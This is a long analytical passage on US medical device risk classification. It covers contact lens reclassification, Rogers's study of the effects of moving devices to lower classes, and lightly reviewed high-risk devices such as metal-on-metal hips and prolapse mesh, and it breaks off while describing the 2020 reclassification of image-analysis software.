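Until July 2012, the FDA had to write a formal regulation to reclassify a type of device based on new information. Congress then let it issue an administrative order instead, which is quicker, but also required a panel meeting. The FDA did not update its procedures until 2018. It had also proposed rewording the definitions of the classes (FDA, 2018), but dropped the proposal after some commenters feared that the new wording would push more devices into Class III and others feared that it would move dangerous ones out of it.

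Congress created the De Novo route in 1997. At first a manufacturer could use it only after applying for 510(k) clearance and failing because nothing equivalent was on sale. Since 2012 manufacturers have been able to apply directly. A manufacturer that wants Class II must propose special controls, such as labelling rules. Sarata traces the Class II status of 23andMe's genetic health risk tests to a De Novo decision. Each decision creates a new device type, and competitors can then use the first device as their predicate. The first manufacturer therefore pays for a classification that its rivals can also use, which may discourage some firms from applying.

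Other reclassifications are rare. The FDA lists 33 moves down and 10 up from 2013 to 2025, with none in 2022 or 2023. Even these totals are inflated, because the list counts variants separately, including three kinds of CPR aid among the moves down and four kinds of blood lancet among the moves up. The list leaves out some actions that eased requirements for many devices at once, such as one in 2015 that, by Rogers's account, exempted more than 200 Class II types from 510(k) clearance. Single-use internal condoms stayed in Class III until 2018.

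Powell's *Changing Our Minds* (2018) describes the FDA's use of its power to reclassify devices as infrequent, untimely and unpredictable. Powell recommends that the agency review approved devices on a regular timetable, adopt a clear standard, rely more on independent panels and rescind faulty decisions more readily. The timetable seems the most useful of these, because a harmless device in Class III causes no injuries that would prompt a review.

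### Contact lenses from 1971 to 1994

Firms had sold hard contact lenses, made almost entirely of the plastic PMMA, since the early 1950s, with few injuries and hardly any regulation. Soft lenses, made of plastics that absorb water, were new. After two court decisions established that the FDA could regulate some devices as drugs, it began regulating contact lenses in 1968. It approved the first soft lens, from Bausch & Lomb, on 18 March 1971, according to Contact Lens Spectrum's *Marking a Milestone in Contact Lenses* (1996).

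In September 1975 the FDA announced that it regarded all contact lenses not made almost entirely of PMMA as new drugs. It worried that an unsafe plastic could damage the eye, that wearers might be unable to care for the lenses properly, and that complex manufacturing could make their quality uneven. These were fair worries about soft lenses, which had been on sale for four years. Eight months later, the 1976 law put soft lenses in Class III because of that announcement. The FDA had not judged them against the definition of Class III, which did not exist in 1975. The same thing happened to rigid gas-permeable lenses, a newer kind that lets oxygen through to the eye.

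In 1982, when nearly a million Americans wore gas-permeable contact lenses, the FDA proposed moving the lenses down to Class I. It was also working on a lower class for daily-wear soft lenses. But in December 1983 it withdrew the gas-permeable proposal. The law required "new information" to move a device to a lower class. The agency interpreted this as valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness, and it found too little such evidence publicly available. The Contact Lens Manufacturers Association sued, arguing that "something has gone very wrong here", and lost in July 1985. The D.C. Circuit attributed the association's troubles to the intricacies of the law and the broad discretion Congress had given the FDA.

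The evidence existed, because firms with approved lenses had submitted clinical data to the FDA, but the data belonged to the firms. Rogers quotes the minutes of an October 1993 expert panel, which record that key data were in premarket approval files and "not publicly available for use", and that the agency had waited ten years as a result. Class III required each firm to produce evidence that its lenses were safe, but because that evidence was confidential, it could not be used to show that Class III was unnecessary.

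Congress was concerned that the FDA was over-regulating many transitional devices. In the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, it required the agency to put daily-wear lenses in Class II unless the agency published a finding by 28 November 1993 that they belonged in Class III. The FDA published no such finding. *Medical Devices; Reclassification of the Daily Wear Soft and Daily Wear Nonhydrophilic* (1994), the FDA order that moved both kinds of lens, took effect on 4 March 1994, more than ten years after the agency had given up on its own proposal.

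After that, the maker of a new daily-wear lens needed 510(k) clearance instead of premarket approval. The FDA's guidance called for laboratory tests of the lens's chemistry, toxicity and microbiology, and for clinical data only if those tests showed that the lens had new characteristics.

Extended-wear lenses, which people keep in overnight, stayed in Class III, where the current federal regulation, eCFR's *Soft (hydrophilic) contact lens*, still puts them. Some wearers had developed corneal ulcers, and in 1989 manufacturers cut the recommended wearing time from 30 days to seven, according to Contact Lens Spectrum's *Special Anniversary Section*. The FDA could correct the over-classification of one use without loosening controls on a more dangerous use of much the same product.

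Cleaning solutions and heat disinfection units for lenses took longer to reclassify. Congress also set a deadline for reviewing them, but did not say that they would move to Class II if the FDA missed it. The agency extended the deadline from December 1992 to December 1993, then missed it. It proposed the change in April 1996 (FDA (1996)) and completed it in June 1997 (FDA (1997)). Charles Kyper, a former director of reclassification in the FDA's device centre, objected that the proposal neither summarised nor listed the safety evidence, so nobody could challenge it, according to The Gray Sheet's *Scientific basis for contact lens accessory downclassification questioned by exFDAer Charles Kyper*. Solutions may have been harder to judge than lenses, but the comparison suggests that a deadline works better if missing it has a consequence.

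### Who gained from the delay

Firms that already had approval benefited most. *The Role of Federal Policy*, a chapter of a 1984 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, attributes the delay mostly to the complexity of the law and less to opposition from some of these firms. A full set of studies for a new lens usually cost $1 million or more. Smaller makers could leave the tissue tests to the supplier of their plastic, but still had to pay $250,000 to $350,000 for clinical trials lasting six to twelve months.

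More than 50 firms made hard lenses, while only a few made gas-permeable ones. According to *The Contact Lens Industry*, Syntex alone accounted for nearly all the lenses of the most popular gas-permeable type, which had 80% of gas-permeable sales. Some rivals sold similar lenses under exemptions meant for clinical trials.

Soft lens makers still competed under Class III. Bausch & Lomb was the only seller until 1975, when rivals began selling lenses made of other plastics. The wholesale price fell from $68.70 that year to $30 in 1982. Most wearers also paid more for examination and fitting than for the lenses. Small manufacturers therefore probably lost more from the delay than wearers did, although nobody can count the lenses those manufacturers never developed.

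### How much approval costs

The average approval costs that Rogers cites, $24 million for the 510(k) route and $75 million for premarket approval, come from a 2010 survey by Josh Makower and colleagues. The survey put the total cost of bringing a Class III device from concept to approval at about $94 million, about four fifths of it for FDA-related activities. The largest item was the main clinical trial.

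These figures are weak evidence of what a lower class would save. The firms estimated their own costs and had a financial interest in lighter review. A careful firm would also do some of the testing even without a regulator. The averages do not describe simple products. A lens maker's $1 million in the early 1980s was a small fraction of $75 million, even allowing for inflation. Rogers's estimates of what happened after reclassification do not depend on the survey.

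### How Rogers measured the effects

Parker Rogers, an economist at Indiana University, compiled a record of FDA reclassifications from 1980 to 2015 and linked device types to patents, FDA submissions, injury reports and insurance claims. The December 2025 version of the study uses a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if patents for a device type rise from 8 a year to 24 after it moves to Class II, while patents for similar types that were not moved rise from 8 to 12, the estimated effect of the move is 12 extra patents a year. This is the rise of 16 minus the rise of 4 that would probably have happened anyway.

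The moves happened in different years, which can distort the result if a type that moved early serves as a comparison for one that moved later. Rogers therefore built a separate data set for each move, with its own comparison group, and stacked them in one regression. There were three kinds of comparison group:

- **Matched:** the two device types that had never moved and had the most similar figures over the previous five years.
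- **Intuitive:** types that treat similar conditions, such as extended-wear lenses for daily-wear ones.
- **Later-treated:** types that the FDA moved only after the period studied.

Each comparison type has its own weakness. Extended-wear lenses, for example, might benefit from research on daily-wear ones, which would make the effect look smaller. Rogers found no sign of such spillovers, and patents in the moved types and the comparison types followed similar trends in the decade before the moves.

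The main analysis of moves from Class III to Class II covers only 12 device types, including soft lenses, gas-permeable lenses, digital mammography machines and spinal fusion devices. Rogers left out 17 types that moved because a firm had petitioned for the change. Patents for those types jumped in the year of the announcement, which suggests that firms petition when they already have new products in mind.

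Most of the moves from Class II to Class I date from 1996 and 1998, when the FDA dropped the 510(k) requirement for many device types at once. Rogers treats all of these as moves to Class I, although the 1998 action was formally an exemption for Class II devices.

### What happened after the moves

The table gives the estimates against matched types, per device type per year.

| Outcome | Class III to II | Class II to I |
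|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before; up 11.6 (about 140%) | 16.5 before; up 10.4 (about 62%, not significant) |
| Devices submitted to the FDA | 0.95 before; up 3.0 (about 315%) | No data |
| New firms submitting devices | 0.07 before; up 0.42 (600%) | No data |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 before; up 6.4 (164%) | 7.5 before; up 5.4 (72%) |
| Price of related procedures | No significant change | Down 32% |
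| Reported hospitalisations | 0.25 before; up 3.0 | 0.14 before; down 1.8 |
| Reported deaths | 0.08 before; up 0.9 (borderline) | 0.21 before; down 0.4 (borderline) |

The 600% rise in new firms after a move from Class III to Class II starts from a very low base. A typical device type attracted about one new firm every fourteen years before the move and about one every two years afterwards. The 600% figure is not comparable with the 72% rise after moves to Class I, which counts firms filing patents because Class I devices need no submission. Measured by firms filing patents, the rise after a move to Class II was 164%.

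After a move to Class II, submissions rose by roughly 850% among firms with the least experience of FDA review, compared with about 50% among the most experienced firms. This fits the contact lens case, in which firms that already had approval had reason to defend Class III. The new patents were also better on average, with two to three times as many citations.

The evidence on innovation is much weaker for moves to Class I. The rise in patents is significant against two of the comparison groups but not against the one Rogers prefers, the matched types. Rogers linked patents to devices by keyword, which also picks up patents on related drugs. When Rogers kept only patents in medical categories other than drugs, the effect almost disappeared.

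Prices probably fell, but by an uncertain amount. Rogers measured what insurers paid for outpatient procedures that use a device, not the price of the device itself. Rogers used a language model to match devices with procedures and could link only 15 of the types that moved to Class I, several of which were routine laboratory tests. The estimated fall of 0.32 in the logarithm of price is a drop of about 27%, not 32%. Matches made by human medical coders covered 48 types and gave a fall of about 13%.

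### Did patients get hurt?

Rogers concludes that serious adverse events did not rise significantly after moves to Class II. This is true of the overall count, but Rogers also estimates about three more hospitalisations a year per device type, whichever of the three comparison groups is used. That increase is statistically significant against the matched types, and against all three groups under an alternative statistical method. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase in harm.

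Some of the increase may have come from more firms selling the devices and more patients using them, which would raise the number of reports even if each device were as safe as before. Rogers could not adjust for this because only three of the 12 device types matched a procedure in the insurance data.

In a rough calculation, Rogers allows for about one extra death a year per device type moved to Class II, with a range from slightly below zero to 2.4. At $10 million per death, the harm is about $11 million a year, compared with $32 million in benefits from new patents. Those benefits still exceed the harm at the top of the range for deaths, $24 million, but the bottom of the range for benefits, about $20 million, does not. Rogers's headline benefit of $53 million a year per type seems to describe moves to Class I, for which Rogers counts fewer deaths and more patents.

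Moving devices to Class I appears to have made them safer. Rogers estimates that hospitalisations were 61% to 71% lower than they would otherwise have been, and deaths perhaps 40% to 70% lower. The estimated reduction of 1.8 hospitalisations a year is larger than the starting figure of 0.14 because it is measured against a rising count. Reports rose everywhere after manufacturers' reports entered the FDA's database in 1996, but they rose less for the device types that moved.

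The obvious worry is that firms reported less once the FDA paid less attention to them. The FDA itself warns against using these reports as a measure of safety, because they are incomplete and unverified and do not show how many people use a device. Rogers offers several checks:

- Reports from sources other than manufacturers, which the 1996 change did not affect, also fell.
- The result held for the 15 types where Rogers could divide injuries by the number of procedures.
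- The types that moved eventually had about half as many recalls as comparable types, though the gap opened only after about seven years and the recall data start in 2000, after the moves.

Together these make it unlikely that under-reporting explains the whole fall. They do not explain why removing a review would make a device safer.

### Lawsuits as a substitute for review

Rogers's leading explanation is legal liability. In the early 1990s, 510(k) clearance often protected a manufacturer from injury claims under state law. When a device moved to Class I, its manufacturer lost that protection and so had more reason to prevent injuries.

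Larger firms should respond more strongly, because a small firm can escape a huge damages award by going bankrupt. Rogers found that after a move to Class I, the chance that a large firm filed at least one patent emphasising safety rose by more than 150%, while small firms responded less and had smaller reductions in serious injuries. The 2015 action removed 510(k) review from more than 200 device types, most of which had no such legal protection to lose, and their safety did not change. If lighter review improved safety by encouraging competition or new designs, injuries should have fallen then too.

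In 1996, just as the first wave of device types moved out of Class II, the Supreme Court weakened the protection from lawsuits for Class II devices generally in *Medtronic v. Lohr*. Manufacturers of the types that stayed therefore became easier to sue as well. If liability was the cause, those types should also have become safer, narrowing the gap between them and the types that moved. The liability explanation is plausible, but the timing makes the comparison a less clean test of it.

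Even if it is right, it depends on courts that can trace an injury to a product and on a firm with money to pay. Rogers suggests requiring small firms to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their devices. This requirement would restore some of the cost that the move to a lower class removed.

### Older devices and the thirty-year mark

Rogers's other explanation is that device types mature. Once manufacturers and regulators know how a type fails, they can write standards for those failures, and a full review of each product adds little. Rogers tested this by comparing the effect of each move with the type's age, counted from the earliest clinical study, patent or FDA submission. Older types did better after a move. On the fitted line, a move to Class II was followed by a rise in the share of reports that were serious only for types younger than about 30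 years, and a move to Class I only for types younger than about 63 years.

Over 80% of current Class III device types are more than 30 years old and a quarter of Class II types are more than 63, so Rogers sees many candidates for a lower class. These thresholds are uncertain. The Class III threshold comes from 25 types, including petitioned ones, and the age effect for Class II is tiny and only borderline significant. A language model supplied many of the ages, and its dates for a test set agreed only fairly well with dates found by hand.

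Choosing devices to reclassify by age alone would also pick the wrong ones. Extended-wear contact lenses have been on sale for more than 30 years and remain in Class III because they can cause corneal ulcers. Some of the device types that the FDA has kept in Class III for decades are probably more dangerous than those it moved to a lower class.

### What the results imply for new technology

The way the FDA selected device types limits how far Rogers's results apply. In 1996 the agency ranked types using a score that combined past deaths and injuries with use and benefits. In 1998 it chose types with no recent reported deaths, well-understood characteristics, and design changes that users would notice or that were unlikely to add risk. Rogers acknowledges that the results describe lower-risk types within each class. Moving a type picked at random could have a very different effect.

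Device types chosen because they had few past injuries would normally have more injuries later, as their rates returned towards the average. This could explain some of the increase after moves to Class II, though matching on past figures should reduce that problem. It does not explain why injuries fell after moves to Class I.

Contact lenses also fit poorly with Rogers's argument that firms could not easily predict the moves. Congress had announced in 1990 that daily-wear lenses would move by late 1993 unless the FDA objected, so a firm with a new lens ready in 1992 had good reason to wait for the cheaper route. Such delays would lower submissions before the move and exaggerate the jump afterwards. This matters because lenses account for two of the 12 types.

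The study covered only established device types, and Rogers says little about what would have happened if the FDA had put soft lenses in Class II in 1976, when they had been on sale for five years and there was not much experience of their long-term effects. Rogers's account implies that an early move would have led to more innovation but also more injuries. Grennan and Town's work on stents, which found that American trials were worth roughly what they cost, suggests a similar tradeoff for a new high-risk product. Both are compatible with putting new technology in a strict class and moving it down once there is enough evidence.

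How much people have learned about a technology's failures matters more than its age. A million people wearing gas-permeable lenses in 1982 could have produced that knowledge quickly, if the FDA had been able to use it. AI hiring tools or exam-marking software could stay poorly understood for much longer, because providers update them often and their mistakes are hard to trace.

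## Hip implants, surgical mesh and defibrillators: devices reviewed too lightly

While the FDA kept contact lenses in Class III, it let some much riskier products onto the market through the lighter 510(k) review. One reason was that some old device types were labeled Class III for decades without having to meet its requirements. Another was that a 510(k) application only has to show that a device resembles an earlier one, so small differences could add up until a new product had little in common with any tested device.

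### High-risk in name only

More than 170 high-risk device types, from artificial hips to heart defibrillators, were already on sale when the device law took effect in 1976. Demanding premarket approval for all of them at once could have cut patients off from products they needed. The FDA therefore let manufacturers use the 510(k) route temporarily, planning to review each type later and either require premarket approval or move it to a lower class (Mooghali, Rathi and colleagues, 2023, *Medical device risk (re)classification*).

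Until the FDA required premarket approval for a type of device sold before the 1976 law, a new product of that type could use the 510(k) route if it was substantially equivalent to an old one. A hip implant designed in the 2000s could therefore benefit from a transition rule meant for the implants of 1976. These devices were in the right class but had to meet only the requirements of a lower one, so checking their classification alone would not have revealed the problem.

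In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing the work, according to *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. At one point the agency moved 38 of the old device types to Class II together, leaving fewer than 30 on which it had taken no action, according to The Gray Sheet's *FDA Issues First Mass Downclassification Of Preamendments Class III Devices*. It still had 26 types to settle in 2009 and finished in 2019, 43 years after the law took effect.

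The FDA was also slow with contact lenses, but that delay led to over-classification because the law kept the strict duties in force in the meantime. Delay on the 1976 types led to under-classification because the law kept only the light duties in force.

### How small differences add up

Most moderate-risk devices reach the market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called a predicate, which may have reached the market in the same way. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* uses the term "predicate creep" for the gradual change that can result, as each device differs slightly from the last in material, power source or the part of the body it is for. If each generation of an implant were 10% larger than the one before, the seventh would be about 77% larger than the first, although nobody had compared the two.

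Surgical mesh is a thin net that surgeons implant to support weak tissue. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015 back through their predicates, as far as public records allowed. The meshes had a median of 33 ancestors over about seven generations. They descended from 400 earlier devices in total, and 97% of those devices descended from six meshes sold before 1976.

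The lack of evidence along a chain of predicates is more worrying than the age of its oldest devices, because every chain has to start somewhere and the law made 1976 the usual starting point. Of the eleven meshes that each had more than 100 descendants, two were older than the law, and six others had no summary of the evidence in the FDA's database. The summaries for the remaining three mentioned laboratory tests but included no clinical data.

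A predicate can also be a device that its maker has pulled from the market. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said in 2012 that the agency had to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. Most recalls are voluntary, so that exception covers few dangerous devices. Zargar and Carr found that 12 of the 74 meshes whose predicates they could identify (16%) descended from at least one of three meshes recalled for serious design or material flaws. The three had been on sale for three to five years before their recalls, long enough for other firms to use them as predicates.

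A new mesh based on a recalled one may not share its flaw, because the firm may have copied the fabric and left out the part that broke. Zargar and Carr accept that it is difficult to measure how far flaws pass from one device to the next. However, *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* cites research in which 4.3% of 510(k) devices relied on a predicate with an ongoing recall, and devices with recalled predicates were more likely to be recalled themselves. Part of that link may arise because some kinds of device are riskier than others, making both predicate and descendant prone to recalls.

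### Metal-on-metal hips

Both causes of under-classification affected hip implants with a metal ball and a metal socket. These were among the pre-1976 device types that the FDA had left on the 510(k) route. In August 2001 an expert panel recommended keeping them in Class III, because too little was known to write special controls for a lower class. That classification should have required premarket approval, but the FDA did not require it until February 2016, in the order *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016).

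During that gap, in 2008, the FDA cleared DePuy's ASR XL Acetabular System. Its surface, metal-on-metal joint and ball size each resembled those of earlier devices, though its ball was larger, and no earlier device had combined the three features. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) calls this a "split predicate" and traces the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices to three hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. All three had gone off the market long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

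The ASR XL had the same problem. Many patients needed surgery to replace it, and doctors worried that chromium shavings from the joint were lodging elsewhere in the body. DePuy eventually recalled it voluntarily. Data from Australia's national joint registry had shown the problem early. After nine months, the ASR XL had a high rate of repeat surgery compared with conventional hips, and the rate then rose sharply. A registry records the implants that work as well as those that fail, so researchers can calculate a failure rate, which they can't do from complaints alone.

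In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study how their products performed after sale, including the levels of metal in patients' blood. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) notes that regulators still needed to find out how much failure rates varied between products and patients. The FDA proposed requiring premarket approval in January 2013. Most of the nine commenters agreed, and the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons argued, much as the panel had in 2001, that the data were too limited to support special controls. Makers had to withdraw any hip for which they had no application on file by 18 May 2016.

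The FDA therefore took almost fifteen years to act on its own panel's conclusion. If it had acted promptly, DePuy would probably have had to run a clinical study before selling the ASR XL. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg think a trial might have caught the high rate of repeat surgery. That seems likely, since a registry could reveal the problem within a year, but it isn't certain, because a trial follows far fewer patients than a national registry. Redberg also warned in a University of California, San Francisco statement (UCSF (2013)) that even premarket approval does not always involve randomised trials.

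### Mesh for prolapse

The FDA put surgical mesh in Class II rather than Class III in 1988, after surgeons had been using it to repair hernias for more than thirty years. In the 1990s gynaecologists began cutting hernia mesh to shape and inserting it through the vagina to treat pelvic organ prolapse, in which the bladder, uterus or rectum drops because the tissue supporting it has weakened. Manufacturers then began making mesh for this use.

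In 1996 the FDA cleared one of the first such products, Boston Scientific's ProteGen Sling. Its predicate was Mersilene, a polyester hernia mesh that nobody had tested in the pelvic floor, according to *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair*. ProteGen came off the market after complications rose (*Global Convergence on the Bioethics of Surgical Implants*), but other meshes had already used it as a predicate. Zargar and Carr count 103 devices descended from ProteGen. The first shaped mesh for prolapse followed in 2002, and the first kits with insertion tools in 2004. Between 2002 and 2013 the FDA cleared more than 100 applications for transvaginal prolapse mesh. The original clearances involved no new clinical studies, according to the FDA's *Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Repair of Pelvic Organ Prolapse* (2019).

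In October 2008, the FDA warned doctors and patients about mesh for prolapse and incontinence after receiving more than 1,000 reports of injuries in three years. It received another 2,874 over the next three years, and reports about prolapse rose more than fivefold. The FDA's *Urogynecologic Surgical Mesh* (2011) cautions that the increase could reflect more operations, more products or greater awareness after the 2008 warning, as well as more injuries.

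The FDA found firmer evidence in published studies. Across 110 studies of 11,785 women, mesh inserted through the vagina wore through the vaginal wall within a year in about 10% of the women who received it. More than half of those affected needed surgery to remove exposed synthetic mesh, and some needed two or three more operations. The FDA found no conclusive evidence that mesh gave better results than ordinary repair with stitches. Mesh did restore the anatomy of the front vaginal wall better, but this did not clearly make women feel better or spare them further surgery for prolapse.

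The same document suggests that most injuries from prolapse mesh went unreported. About 300,000 American women had prolapse surgery in 2010. Surgeons used mesh in a third of the operations and inserted it through the vagina in three quarters of those, or about 75,000. If the mesh wore through in 10% of these women, that would be some 7,500 women from one year's operations. From 2008 to 2010, the FDA received 1,503 reports of every kind about prolapse mesh. The comparison is rough because the 10% is an average over many products.

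In September 2011 an expert panel recommended moving the mesh to Class III but left hernia mesh, incontinence slings and mesh inserted through the abdomen in Class II. From January 2012 the FDA issued 131 study orders requiring 34 manufacturers to compare their products with ordinary repair. Most firms stopped selling the mesh instead. That does not prove they thought it dangerous, because a three-year study might not have been worth the cost even for a harmless product with modest sales.

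The FDA proposed reclassifying the mesh in 2014 and did so in January 2016 with the order *Reclassification of Surgical Mesh for Transvaginal Pelvic Organ Prolapse Repair* (2016). About 70 of the roughly 200 comments came from patients or their families, who described chronic pain, perforated organs and repeated operations. About 50 comments asked for a ban, a recall or a halt to use. The agency refused, saying that it lacked enough evidence for a ban or recall and that mesh might help some women with severe or recurrent prolapse. It had already denied a 2011 petition from the consumer group Public Citizen to take the product off the market, according to Mesh Medical Device News Desk's *The Road to FDA Approval for Pelvic Organ Mesh*.

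Manufacturers had until July 2018 to apply for premarket approval. That month the FDA ordered the last mesh for the back vaginal wall off the market, which left three products, two from Boston Scientific and one from Coloplast. In February 2019 a panel advised that mesh should have to work better than ordinary repair after three years and be about as safe. On 16 April the FDA rejected all three applications and told the companies to stop selling immediately, because they had not given reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness (FDA).

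The final study results, which the FDA published in 2021 and 2022, are more favourable to mesh than this history suggests. After three years, all the products had done about as well as ordinary repair on effectiveness and safety (FDA). The FDA still considers the benefits too small to justify the risk of erosion, which ordinary repair does not carry.

For most women that seems right, because a product that is no better than the alternative has to be at least as safe in every respect. The case is weaker for women whose prolapse has come back after ordinary surgery. The American Urogynecologic Society argued in 2013 that mesh could be the best option for some of them, and the FDA says few studies have looked at recurrent prolapse. The 2019 order took mesh away from these women too. A manufacturer could still seek approval for recurrent prolapse alone, but it would have to pay for the trial.

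### The last 26 types

The FDA dealt with the remaining device types from 1976 through its 515 Program Initiative, launched in 2009. It reviewed the existing evidence for each type and then decided on a class. Mooghali and colleagues studied all 26 decisions.

| Device types | Total | Stayed high-risk | Moved down | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| For heart and circulation | 12 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
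| Implanted | 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Life-sustaining | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| At least one Class I recall before the decision | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Recall classes are numbered in the opposite order from device classes, so a Class I recall is the most serious kind. It covers products with a reasonable chance of causing death or serious harm.

The table's labels are misleading about what changed, because all 26 types had been using the 510(k) route. The ten that "stayed" high-risk, including metal-on-metal hips, now faced a much stricter review, while the ten that "moved down" kept the review they already had, usually with special controls added. Those that moved down included the machine that takes over the work of a patient's lungs for long periods. Although it keeps people alive, the FDA concluded that doctors understood it well and that testing and labelling rules could control its risks.

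Past recalls were only loosely related to whether a device type stayed high-risk. Half of the eight types with a Class I recall did, compared with a third of the 18 without one. The FDA's expert panels supported nearly all of the decisions, but Mooghali and colleagues found none that rested on a newly conducted clinical study, even though doctors had been using many of these devices for decades. The researchers suggest requiring two independent clinical studies before a panel meets. This would have given panels better evidence but lengthened a process that already took ten years. Requiring studies only for types with a record of serious recalls might be less burdensome.

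### Splitting a type in two

Moving a whole device type to a higher or lower class does not help if only some of its devices are dangerous. For six of the 26 types, the FDA put the high-risk devices in a separate category and moved the others to Class II.

One example is the pump that circulates a patient's blood from outside the body while the heart is stopped for open-heart surgery. The FDA found that one type of these pumps could cause strokes and death, but that laboratory tests could show whether a pump created the bubbles or clots responsible. In 2015 it put that type in Class II for this use.

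Manufacturers had meanwhile used the same pumps as predicates for a device that doctors insert through the skin to support a failing heart temporarily. The FDA found significant differences between the two and too little evidence that the inserted pumps were safe and effective, so it put them in Class III. With one category, it would have had to either require clinical studies for ordinary surgical pumps or keep clearing the inserted ones without them.

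Regulators treated mesh similarly, keeping hernia mesh in Class II when they moved prolapse mesh to a higher class. They also put contact lenses in two classes, depending on whether people wear them overnight. Splitting a category reduces both kinds of misclassification, but regulators have to know which difference matters. A split by use also depends on users keeping to the intended use. Nothing about hernia mesh in the 1990s stopped surgeons from cutting it up for another purpose, and the same could happen with any product that the law classifies by intended use.

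### Defibrillators

The defibrillators on the walls of airports and offices, which shock a stopped heart back into rhythm, were also among the last 26. The FDA kept them in Class III and required premarket approval. In the three years before that decision, manufacturers had issued more than 40 recalls of moderate or high seriousness, affecting over 2 million devices. Some commenters objected that requiring approval could make defibrillators scarcer and more expensive or discourage better designs. The agency gave manufacturers a 15-month extension so that sales could continue while they gathered evidence.

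The objection deserved an answer, because a missing defibrillator can be worse than an unreliable one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 buildings each have a defibrillator that works 97% of the time, and that stricter review raises this to 99%. If every building has one emergency, the number of defibrillators that work rises from 97 to 99. But if higher prices lead three of the buildings to go without, the number falls to about 96, one fewer than before the stricter review.

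The extension addressed the risk of a sudden shortage but not lasting price increases. It also let defibrillators stay on sale longer without approval. That seems a fair trade for a device whose users would mostly die without it, but it would have been a poor one for prolapse mesh, because surgeons could offer another operation.

### What recall counts can show

The intra-aortic balloon pump, which inflates and deflates inside the body's main artery to help a weak heart, is the most striking sign that errors persisted. The FDA split the type in 2013 and moved some uses to Class II. According to Mooghali and colleagues, the pump had 18 Class I recalls before that decision and 69 after it, while all 26 device types together had 88 before their decisions.

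Balloon pumps had used the 510(k) route all along, so moving them to Class II did not make their review lighter. The 69 recalls are therefore better evidence that this type of device was a doubtful candidate for Class II than that lighter review made the pumps more dangerous.

Even that conclusion needs care, because a count of recalls cannot separate danger from other causes. One fault can lead to several recalls if a company sells several models, a heavily used device has more chances to fail, and companies report more when a regulator is watching them closely. The FDA had a similar problem with mesh, when it could not say what lay behind the rise in reports. Knowing the number of patients treated would help, as it did in the Australian registry. Still, 69 recalls of the most serious kind in about ten years are hard to attribute to counting and reporting practices alone, and the FDA should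 at least explain why the type belongs in Class II.

Mooghali and colleagues propose that the FDA set a threshold of serious recalls at which it would consider moving a device type to a higher risk class. A threshold would keep the agency from putting off the question, but a raw count would single out widely used devices and give companies a reason to avoid issuing recalls. Serious injuries per thousand patients would be a better trigger where the data exist.

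### What set off the corrections

For contact lenses, the pressure for change came from manufacturers who wanted cheaper access to the market, and the decisive step was a deadline set by Congress. For hips and mesh, it came from injured patients, recalls and lawsuits. Surgeons could publish their results and patients could describe their injuries without anyone's permission, while the lens makers' evidence sat in confidential files that the FDA could not use.

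Lawsuits mattered partly because light review left patients freer to sue than premarket approval would have. The law firm Knobbe Martens thought the 2016 mesh orders might have been a response to suits against Johnson & Johnson, Boston Scientific and others. But the FDA cited the panel's advice and the published evidence, and it had proposed the orders two years earlier, so the influence of the suits is uncertain. The suits may have done more to persuade companies to leave the market than to change the FDA's policy.

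Visible harm did not reliably speed up the FDA's formal decisions. The agency took twelve years to move gas-permeable lenses to a lower risk class after first proposing it in 1982, and about fifteen to require approval for metal-on-metal hips after its panel's advice. Prolapse mesh moved to Class III a little over seven years after the first public warning, and sales ended more than ten years after it. Australia relied on published studies to remove the mesh in December 2017, sixteen months before the United States did.

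The FDA's main advantage with mesh was that it could act before it finished reclassifying the device. Its study orders drove most manufacturers out of the market four years before mesh reached Class III. In 1983, it had no comparable way to help a small lens maker, which had to choose between paying for clinical trials and waiting for the law to change.

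## Medical software, moved down in the United States and up in the EU

Patients usually know when a hip implant or mesh is failing. Errors in software that reads scans are harder to notice because a doctor makes the final decision, so the mistake looks like the doctor's. The FDA lowered its requirements for one large group of medical programs in 2020, while the EU raised its requirements for most medical software in 2021.

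### Software that marks suspicious spots

Computer-aided detection software marks places on a medical image that might show disease, such as a cluster of bright specks on a mammogram, so that the radiologist looks at them again. It does not make a diagnosis. The FDA approved the first such program for mammograms, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, in June 1998. It started in Class III because it was a new kind of device. By 2018, eleven programs for mammograms, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and dental X-rays had gone through premarket approval.

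Very similar programs, which looked for lung nodules or colon polyps on CT scans, were in the lower Class II because the FDA had grouped them with the systems hospitals use to store and view images. In June 2018 the agency proposed to put both groups in the same class and set out its evidence in the Federal Register (2018). No company had ever recalled one of the Class II programs. Companies had recalled Class III programs three times, never for the most serious kind of danger, and the only recall in the previous ten years was of a program sold without approval. The FDA had received one adverse event report about the Class III programs, and none in the previous ten years.

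The FDA also drew on two expert panels, published studies and its own experience reviewing the programs. As with contact lenses, the law limited the agency to public evidence, but this time researchers had published enough that it did not need manufacturers' confidential files.

FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020) moved the software to Class II from 21 February 2020. A new program still needs 510(k) clearance, and its manufacturer has to meet special controls:

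- Tests must show that doctors read images better with the program than without it, in the kind of patients it is meant for.
- The test images must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients at different stages of disease, to estimate performance for each group.
- The label must describe the right patients, the compatible scanners, the training doctors need and the situations in which the program is likely to fail.

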